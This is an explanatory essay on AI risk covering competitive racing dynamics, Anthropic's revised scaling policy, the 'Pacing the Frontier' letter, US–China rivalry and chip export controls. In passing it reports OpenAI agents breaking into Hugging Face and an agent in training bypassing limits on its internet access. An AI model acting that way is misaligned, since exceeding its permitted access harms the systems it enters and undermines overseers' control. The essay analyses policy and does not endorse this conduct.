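There is also little evidence that the process has begun. The payroll data show no general loss of jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment and real wages eventually grew strongly after information technology spread. A theory of slow decline can be hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat almost any bad news as confirmation. It would be easier to assess if they said in advance what they expect, such as a falling share of national income going to wages, or more government decisions that no person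 can overturn. If those measures stayed level while AI took over a large share of work, the argument would look much weaker.

Developers could not detect this kind of economic harm in a pre-release test, because it would result from millions of separate decisions to use AI. But they could make a model's decisions easier for people to check and reverse. That would help a citizen challenge a ministry that used the model, as long as the ministry still allowed challenges.

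### What this means for the two frames

A model could pass every technical safety test and still contribute to all of these harms. But central banks and economists already monitor several of them, which is a reason to leave them out of release reviews.

The broad frame also helps governments plan for risks that affect one another. For example, mass unemployment and investment losses could happen together if capable models became very cheap, because employers could replace staff for almost nothing while developers earned too little to repay their debts. A government might prepare for only one of these, since mass unemployment seems to require AI to succeed and investment losses seem to require it to disappoint. If they happened together, it would have to support both unemployed workers and weakened banks with less tax revenue.

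Safety measures can also add to economic risks. Weapons safeguards work best when few developers have the most capable models, but that also reduces competition and leaves more firms dependent on the same model. A developer's safety team has little reason to examine those side effects, and a competition lawyer may not know why the safeguards exist.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues for a wider safety agenda that still rests on measurable problems. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that about two-thirds proposed or tested specific ways to reduce harm. Her proposals include a confidential database of near misses, like the one used in aviation. Such a database could reveal that several firms had suffered the same fault, but it would miss harms from ordinary use, such as a fall in hiring.

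Developers' records could fill part of that gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate automation from assistance only because Anthropic had published data on what people ask Claude to do. A financial regulator would need comparable records from every large developer to find out how many banks use the same model to approve loans.

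## How competition between companies and states weakens safety

Competition can lead people to take risks even when they would prefer to be careful. For example, an AI developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### What accident and misuse leave out

Discussions of AI risk often divide harms into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, so the obvious remedy is to punish a criminal or find a more careful engineer. They propose adding a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI.

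Railways may have helped cause the First World War even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. On one prominent account, railway timetables were so interlocked that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which left governments less time to find out what their neighbours meant to do. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the war.

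AI could put similar pressure on countries with nuclear weapons, which rely on being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them. The resulting war need not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

A fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars illustrates how incentives can affect developers' safety decisions. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off, so a better vision system would not have helped. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a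 new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

The crash was still an accident, and one manager could have prevented it by insisting on the brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one person's behavior would not change the risk much. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than what set it off. The comparison fits an industry in which ten teams are under the same pressure better than it fits one team's decision about one brake. Structural risk is hard to count as a separate category because a careless engineer and a bad incentive can both contribute to the same event.

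A legislature can require every carmaker in its country to keep emergency braking switched on, so that none loses business to competitors by doing so, but no authority can impose such a rule on rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries adopted them and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

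### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of pressure, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

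A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity is μ, the weight of capability. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety, but if μ is small, a slight cut can put a team ahead.

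Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
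- It causes a disaster slightly more often in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*ne*). If that value exceeds 1, they take every precaution, so equilibrium safety is the smaller of 1 and μ/(*ne*).

When two teams compete with μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims.

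### When a wider gap brings more hostility

The formula can also illustrate how a policy might backfire. Suppose a government uses export controls to limit a rival's access to advanced chips. This widens the spread in the teams' capabilities, represented by μ, from 1 to 1.2. If the rival's resentment also raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, safety with two teams falls from 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 to 1.2/(2 × 1) = 0.6. The risk of disaster rises from 37.5% to 40% because enmity grows by 25% and μ by only 20%.

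This reading is an illustration, not a finding of the paper. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, so people can do little to change it. A real policy would also hold back one particular team, whereas every team in the model draws its capability from the same range. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for actual developers.

The result also depends on what the teams know. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's, and they give these risks for the same two cases:

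| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 0.8 | μ = 1.2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Only its own capability | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 58.7% | 60.2% |

In the middle row, the policy reduces the risk. Enmity has less influence there because the risk depends on μ/(1 + *e*) instead of μ/*e*. The model therefore shows that extra hostility can cancel the benefit, but not that pushing rivals apart is dangerous.

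Surprisingly, it also implies that transparency can reduce safety, because teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could overtake only by dropping below 0.2, and its AI would then succeed less than 20% of the time. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. At the same level of enmity, a leader with a smaller lead would have to take fewer precautions, and one with a lead of 0.6 could take all of them.

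Publishing test results may therefore do some harm, because rivals can learn from them how close they are. But the finding concerns information about capability, and developers could still benefit from knowing that their rivals are taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements.

The model assumes a single race with one prize, whereas several developers now make money from similar AI models. It treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although a developer whose coding agent wipes databases will lose customers. Both simplifications probably exaggerate the temptation to neglect safety. But the model assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers may underestimate the danger, and would then take too few precautions even if they were on good terms with their rivals. The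 model also leaves out regulators, binding agreements and bystanders, and assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous ability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it manages catastrophic risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

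Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives much the same reason. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face such a race, though the policy says this has not happened yet.

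Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable future models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a similar model can show it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing. It therefore makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is where safety is lowest in the model with public capabilities. If two developers with this policy were level and neither could verify the other's safeguards, the policy wouldn't require either to wait.

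Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on an anti-regulatory political climate and on tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had passed a threshold. It also said that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, citing a RAND report that called the highest of RAND's security standards "currently not possible". Even a developer with no rivals would have struggled to meet that standard.

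The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and the old policy had given it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold. Admitting it could have meant a pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse.

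Competition has sometimes helped safety. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies have since copied Anthropic's use of classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it could adopt those safeguards without waiting for anyone else. Companies seem willing to match one another's precautions when the burden is moderate, but the burden of a long pause would be greater.

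### A request for brakes, and some braking

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and could then improve faster than people can understand or control. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

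The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 two days later (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies welcomed the idea of being able to slow development.

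The letter does not ask anyone to pause, and its supporters disagree about what should happen next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

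The signatories work in the industry, so they are well placed to describe the pressure, but they also have a reason to emphasise it, because it makes their employer's speed look like somebody else's fault. An agreement would be hard to reach in any case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that it would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor it, and enough political power to punish anyone who crosses it. They point out that states have reached such agreements before, even in tense times, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

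Some companies have slowed down without an agreement. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models, after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access.

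These pauses count against the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But they followed incidents in the companies' own systems, and the ones in August were short. A developer may find it easier to stop for two weeks after a break-in than for a year over a danger that has not yet materialised. The pauses are also consistent with the race model, in which teams usually take some precautions, but too few.

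### Whether the United States and China are racing

Competition between American companies is easy to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that there is a similar race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In their view, China doesn't appear to be trying to build it first, at least in public. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US government has even allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, under certain conditions, which would be a strange decision if the two countries were racing for supremacy.

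Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which could benefit if the government feared China more than it feared their products. Some people who make this claim probably believe it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

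This is good evidence against the claim that China has openly committed to a race, but weaker evidence about what China is doing in secret. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Both countries also want strong AI industries, and each could neglect safety for that reason without planning to dominate the world.

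Belief in a race can affect policy whether or not the belief is true. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. If China sees Washington abandon rules to win, it may conclude that it has to race as well, and US policy would then have partly caused the race that Americans feared.

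### Whether a secure lead would buy time

People who accept that racing is dangerous can still want their own side to be well ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage on safety. A country that needs six extra months to make a system safe can take them and still finish first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a month ahead. The race model supports this argument when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety rises with its lead, as long as enmity doesn't rise faster.

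Abiri doubts that such leads last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But test scores can make a gap look smaller than it is. If the leader improves from 80% to 98% on a test and its rival from 71% to 96%, the gap falls from nine points to two, but the rival goes from making about one and a half times as many errors as the leader to making twice as many. A lead of a few months could still be valuable if developers used it for safety work, though espionage could end it early.

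Rendall and colleagues warn that a government that expects an enemy to gain a decisive advantage might act first, by sabotaging the enemy's data centres or even going to war. They see reasons to doubt this, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most policymakers probably regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the danger would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

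They also worry that ignorance could cause a war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. In the race model, by contrast, ignorance of capability makes teams more careful. Both arguments can be true because they concern different disasters, so openness about capabilities could make war less likely but reckless development more likely.

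The argument for a lead also assumes that the leader would use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration, which has said it intends to pursue global AI dominance, cares much whether superintelligent systems would share human aims. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised in writing to delay while it has a significant lead, but it decides for itself whether it has one.

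Even a government that wanted to use its country's lead in AI to work on safety would have to get its companies to slow down together. Suppose the best Chinese model is nine months behind the best American one, and four American developers are within two months of each other. The United States could pause for six months and stay ahead of China, but a developer that paused alone for six months would fall behind the other three. To avoid that, it would need a government order covering all four or an agreement with the other three.

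## How export controls are meant to reduce AI risk, and what they have achieved

A government can also protect its country's lead by slowing down a rival. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Some supporters think this can make AI safer. Their argument has four steps, each with assumptions that could be false.

1. The government lists a chip or machine and refuses licences to sell it to China. This assumes that officials do refuse, that manufacturers can't design a legal product that is nearly as good, and that no other country sells an equivalent.
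2. Chinese developers then have less compute. This assumes that they can't make up the loss by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or using Chinese ones.
3. With less compute, they build weaker models, or build them later. This assumes that compute largely determines what a model can do, and that better methods or copying can't replace it.
4. The delay reduces risk. Hostile states and criminals have fewer dangerous models to misuse, American developers have more time for safety work, or Washington can offer chips in return for a safety agreement. This assumes that attackers can't find an equally good model elsewhere, that developers use the time well, or that both governments want to bargain.

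American officials have mostly given other reasons for export controls. The 2023 rules were meant to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In 2026 the government emphasised American technological superiority. Export controls could serve either aim without making any model safer.

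### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and their use in supercomputers, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so the company slowed the data connection and sold nearly the same processor to China as the A800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 of the more powerful H800s before the bureau restricted both models in October 2023.

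Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government began requiring an export licence for the chip in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a much wider system, the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security measures, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's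 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had until then refused licences for such chips by default, but would now consider each application on its merits. An exporter had to show that American customers would face no delay and that total shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of those to the United States. A laboratory in the United States also had to confirm the chips' specifications.

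By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 makes this harder. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies headquartered in China, Russia or about 20 other countries more compute than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, and that the rule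 exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

The rule may leave some room for evasion. A Chinese developer might rent 700 chips at each of ten unrelated data centres, although it would struggle to use all 7,000 for a single training run. Officials may also find it hard to tell whether a customer is using its chips for recommendations or for training a language model.

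Congress may go further. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three measures, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains:

- The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and would require exported chips to have some security mechanism, such as a way to check their location.
- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.
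- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Support for the bills grew after The New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed as a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed is a Singaporean data centre company and a major Nvidia customer. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November. As of 3 December the bills had not become law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

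The first assumption, that officials refuse licences and companies can't design around the limits, has therefore held only some of the time. Chinese buyers had a year to stock up on A800s and H800s, and more than a year to buy H20s. If the 880,000 approved chips were all H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, they would provide more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

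### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up four sources.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
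| Chinese companies' chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

China's total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which is roughly 14% of the world's supply of 20 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second ChinaTalk article by a different author, estimates how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known work and also arrives at about 2.8 million. It concedes that both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

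Without the rented chips, China's share is about 9%. The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar figure in *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to put 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch, but nobody has suggested that China's supply is close to America's.

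H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and ignore memory, so they describe a chip's value for training better than its value for running models. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for answering users' requests. A country short of compute for training could therefore have plenty for running thousands of copies of an existing model, and some forms of misuse, such as a large cyberattack by AI agents, depend on running many copies.

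Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch collected indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated volume each handled. Journalists can find these sellers because reselling controlled chips is not a crime in China.

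Two cases account for most of the first count, which excludes undetected smuggling. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other case, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China. The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the total even more. If investigators know of 200,000 chips that got through, the true total is 250,000 if they detect 80% of smuggling, but 2 million if they detect 10%. Epoch considers both rates plausible.

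Other estimates that appear to support Epoch's share its methods. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk based its figure on that estimate, and Epoch based its count of sellers on the same model. Trade data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to compute, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, though trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

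Export controls can raise costs for their target even when some chips are smuggled past them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a developer that depends on them gets half to two-thirds as much compute for its money. Nvidia also won't repair them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch judged that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

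Renting access to chips probably gives China more compute than smuggling does, and until November it was usually legal. Earlier in 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they generally needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, but it did not make legitimate data centres stop using the chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk estimated a larger share, though its figures ranged widely, from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The new rule could reduce China's compute more than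 any crackdown on smugglers, if the Commerce Department enforces it.

### Whether controls helped China's chip industry

Critics say cutting China off from American chips gave it a reason to make its own. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998. That law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles to keep American technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions.

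He fears the same result with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese manufacturers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centres to use them.

Huawei's AI chip production has grown fast. The company reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In a later study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. But Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so its 2026 output amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates, Huawei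 would produce at most 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

Part of that output also depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei would then depend mainly on China's short supply of domestically made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If it had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

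The satellite example applies only partly to chips, because other countries could already make satellite parts, while many steps of chip production have only one to three suppliers in the world (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch doubts that it will produce its own before 2030. China's leading chip manufacturer therefore fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does.

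The American ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while the ban on equipment limits how many chips it can make for them. As long as Huawei sells everything it can produce, extra customers don't raise this year's output much, though their money can pay for new factories. The critics' argument will become stronger if China learns to make the equipment, because the chip ban would still create customers for Huawei but the equipment ban would no longer limit its supply.

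It is also unclear how much of the demand for Chinese chips comes from the controls. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would favour Chinese chips in any case, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Events since July 2025 give this some support, because China restricted the H20 soon after Washington allowed it. But the restriction also fits the critics' account, because after three years of American controls Beijing may have wanted to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

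Townhall also worries that American companies will lose the overseas sales that help to pay for research. That depends on whether they can sell the same production elsewhere. The Institute for Progress says Nvidia moved some production capacity from H200s to newer chips because American demand was so strong. When demand is that strong, a blocked sale to China need not reduce Nvidia's revenue. If demand for AI fell and Nvidia had chips it could not sell, the lost Chinese orders would reduce its revenue.

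### Whether less compute has meant weaker models

Even a large loss of compute may cause only a short delay, because the compute used for the best models grows quickly. Suppose leading developers use four times as much compute each year as the year before, and a country's largest training runs shrink in proportion to its total supply.

- A country with an eighth of its rival's compute is 18 months behind, all else being equal.
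- A control that removes a quarter of a country's compute delays it by about two and a half months.
- Now suppose the country would have had 4 million chips, and the control blocks a million of them. If smuggling and renting replace 600,000, it loses only a tenth of its compute, and the delay falls to less than a month.

The calculation assumes that only compute matters. Belfield says a key assumption of his own proposals is that compute will continue to drive much of AI's progress, and he accepts that they would be much less attractive if it didn't. Developers with little compute can improve their methods, copy published techniques, or train a model on a better model's answers.

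Chip scarcity may have made Chinese developers more efficient, as critics of the controls often say, but this is hard to establish. The critics' usual example is DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s. That was impressive, but DeepSeek might have worked on efficiency anyway, since a cheaper method saves money whatever the supply of chips. Also, Nvidia had designed the H800 to get around the first version of the rules, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects a gap in the controls.

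Export controls can also keep a rival behind without keeping it below a dangerous level of capability, because developers find ways to build the same model with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given model and everyone learns it, a developer with eight times as much compute as its rival keeps that advantage and can use the method to build something better, so its lead may survive. But suppose a model needs 100,000 chips to become useful for making weapons, and a hostile state has 60,000. The same method would reduce the requirement to 50,000, and that state would have enough.

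Abiri's figures and Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate both suggest that Chinese models are only slightly behind, while the difference in compute alone would suggest a much larger gap. Critics infer that the controls failed, but that depends on how Chinese models would have performed without them, which test scores don't measure. If a Chinese developer is six months behind now, the controls may have delayed it by six months, or it may have been just as far behind with unrestricted access to chips.

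Controls also take time to have an effect, since a developer that bought H800s in 2023 could still be using them in 2026. Singh also reports a social media post by one researcher, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If he is right, the controls failed to keep those chips from Chinese developers, and the models are very little evidence of what those developers could do without American hardware.

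A lasting Chinese lag would not prove that export controls work, because Chinese developers might be behind for other reasons, such as having less money. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The firms might earn less because a shortage of chips has made their models weaker, or because they have fewer customers who are willing to pay. A lack of either chips or money could also explain why Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

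Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese developers with one another. If those that rent Blackwell chips abroad keep releasing better models than equally skilled competitors that depend on Huawei chips, access to American chips probably makes a difference. Researchers could also check whether the gap widens a year or two after each time the rules are tightened and narrows after each time they are loosened. But the rules have changed so often that one change has hardly had time to take effect before the next.

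There is better evidence about what unrestricted sales would do. The Institute for Progress examined the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia might sell to China, and estimated that a training cluster built from it would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best chips. If sales were unrestricted, Chinese developers could have supercomputers as powerful as American ones. The estimate covers hardware and can't establish how good the resulting models would be, but it suggests that ending the controls would remove a real disadvantage for Chinese developers.

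### From a delay to a safer world

If the controls delay Chinese models by six months, the benefit depends on what people do with that time, and there is little evidence on this.

Delaying Chinese models can reduce misuse if the people most likely to misuse them have no alternative. The delay would probably hinder China's military, which may not want to rely on foreign models, more than a criminal gang, which can use any model it can download or rent. Chinese developers also publish many of their models with open weights, so if a chip shortage delays one of those releases, possible targets everywhere have more time to fix their vulnerabilities. But chip controls would not stop an American developer from publishing an equally capable model in the meantime.

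American developers may not use the extra time for safety work, because they would still be competing with one another.

Belfield proposes using the controls as leverage. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import the best chips only if international inspectors had certified its rules for frontier AI. Governments would first register each advanced chip under a unique ID, then track chips from owner to owner with random audits, and later build security features into the hardware.

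Export controls could be used as a bargaining tool if China were allowed to obtain chips in exchange for accepting inspections. This could make an agreement easier to check, since inspectors can count chips more easily than copies of a model. But the more compute China can make, smuggle or rent, the less reason it has to accept inspections. Controls may also provoke retaliation or make China less willing to negotiate.

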